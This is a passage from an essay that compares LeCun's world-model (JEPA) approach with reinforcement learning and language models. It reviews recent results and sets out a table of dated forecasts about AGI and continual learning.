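LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, which has raised more than $1 billion. He told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end (Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September he argued that AI would never master the physical world through language and tokens alone (Leiphone (2026), *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*). He still holds that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that RL should be used sparingly to correct its mistakes.

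LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It compresses the picture into a short list of numbers and predicts only how those numbers will change, so it can ignore details that don't matter, unlike a video generator, which has to predict every pixel. It then plans as his earlier designs did, by comparing predicted results with the goal.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns both to propose actions and to predict their effects. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. This is clear progress without a reward, but the comparisons were with other JEPAs rather than RL, and the system still failed on more than half of the longer tasks.

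The hobby project *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) illustrates why long tasks are hard. It trained a JEPA on the game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines and could move Mario to nearby goals. With a more distant goal, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle. The planner chose actions that made the screen look more like the goal, but progress in a game sometimes requires moving away from the goal first.

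Searching further ahead quickly takes too much computation. With five possible actions, there are about 10 million sequences of 10 steps and about 10^70 sequences of 100. AlphaGo Zero reduced this problem by forecasting the winner, and the critic in LeCun's design has a similar role. If training a good critic requires a lot of trial and error, RL could be a large part of his system.

It is also unclear whether language models lack a world model. Transformer describes a small GPT-style model that developed an internal representation of the Othello board after training only on lists of moves. Another model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. The model also did badly when researchers asked for detours, according to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. The same article quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint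 that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

LeCun's view would be harder to defend if robots trained by imitation and RL could handle unfamiliar objects and homes as well as robots that plan with a world model, without needing more practice. He could reply that robots trained this way had learned a world model implicitly, but that would weaken his case for building one as a separate component.

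### Forecasts with dates

Few of these views give a date by which they should come true. Silver and Sutton include a chart of RL's share of the field's effort and computing power, but call it a sketch. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said there is roughly a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, without saying how to check this. The table lists more specific forecasts.

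| Forecast | Made | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026 (Patel) | December 2025 | Arguably met, if Cursor's updates to Composer count |
| Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years (Patel) | December 2025 | Open until 2030–2035 |
| By 2030, models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars but won't have automated all knowledge work (Patel) | December 2025 | Open |
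| The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is below 0.1%, and RL won't scale much further (*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*) | November 2025 | Open, but the RL part has no threshold |
| Much better continual learning within a couple of years (Sutton) | 2026 | Due around 2028 |
| A trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts could be possible in 5 to 10 years (Javed) | 2026 | Open until 2031–2036 |

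The November 2025 essay also stated that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and that even a million times more data and compute would probably not change this. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 disproved this prediction.

A forecast of 0.1% is hard to test unless the event happens. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what occurred. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, a 0.1% forecast and a 5% forecast get almost the same score, −0.001 and −0.051. If it has arrived, they score −6.9 and −3.0. The forecasters would also have to agree on what AGI means. The essay's definition requires fast learning from little new data, while Patel's is about jobs.

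The disagreement between Patel and the AI Futures Project should be easier to settle. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the group now estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start in 2027. The estimate responds to recent progress in automating AI research. Patel thinks it very unlikely that a system without basic human learning abilities could discover how to learn like a person. He also expects continual learning to improve gradually, so that competitors can copy each advance.

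### Disagreements about facts and about the word "RL"

People who expect RL to spread and people who say it only adjusts a model's existing abilities often agree about what will happen. A developer could spend more on RL than on pretraining, and apply it to tasks from hundreds of occupations, but only make existing abilities more reliable. The two groups' predictions differ only on whether the extra RL will produce abilities that the same money could not have produced if spent on better data or examples.

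Silver and Sutton use "RL" much more broadly than the ICML paper does. They define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether it changes its weights or only adapts to feedback in its context. By that definition, a chatbot with fixed weights that reads an error message and tries another command is doing a little RL. In the ICML paper, RL means a costly training stage that follows pretraining. A future in which agents constantly adapt to feedback but receive little reward training would therefore support both positions, though it would not satisfy Sutton, who insists in the interview that the weights must change.

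Sutton and LeCun also disagree less than their language suggests. Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is an RL system that learns a world model and plans with it (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025). LeCun has worked with researchers at New York University on a world model that adjusts during planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026). Sutton describes planning as maximising a reward and LeCun describes it as minimising a cost, but this is mostly a difference in wording.

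LeCun and Sutton differ over how much an agent can learn by watching. LeCun expects observation to supply most of a world model, with trial and error filling the gaps. Sutton expects the agent's own actions to be central, because nobody can demonstrate which muscle movements will work in another body. Researchers could test this by training two identical robots for the same amount of time, one mostly by watching videos and the other mostly by practising. They could then compare how well the robots handle new tasks.

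Silver and the ICML paper have the most direct factual disagreement. Silver is betting that RL can produce broad intelligence without human examples, while the paper predicts that this approach will be expensive and unreliable. If Ineffable Intelligence publishes a broadly capable agent and its full training cost, other researchers could compare it with a pretrained model given the same budget.
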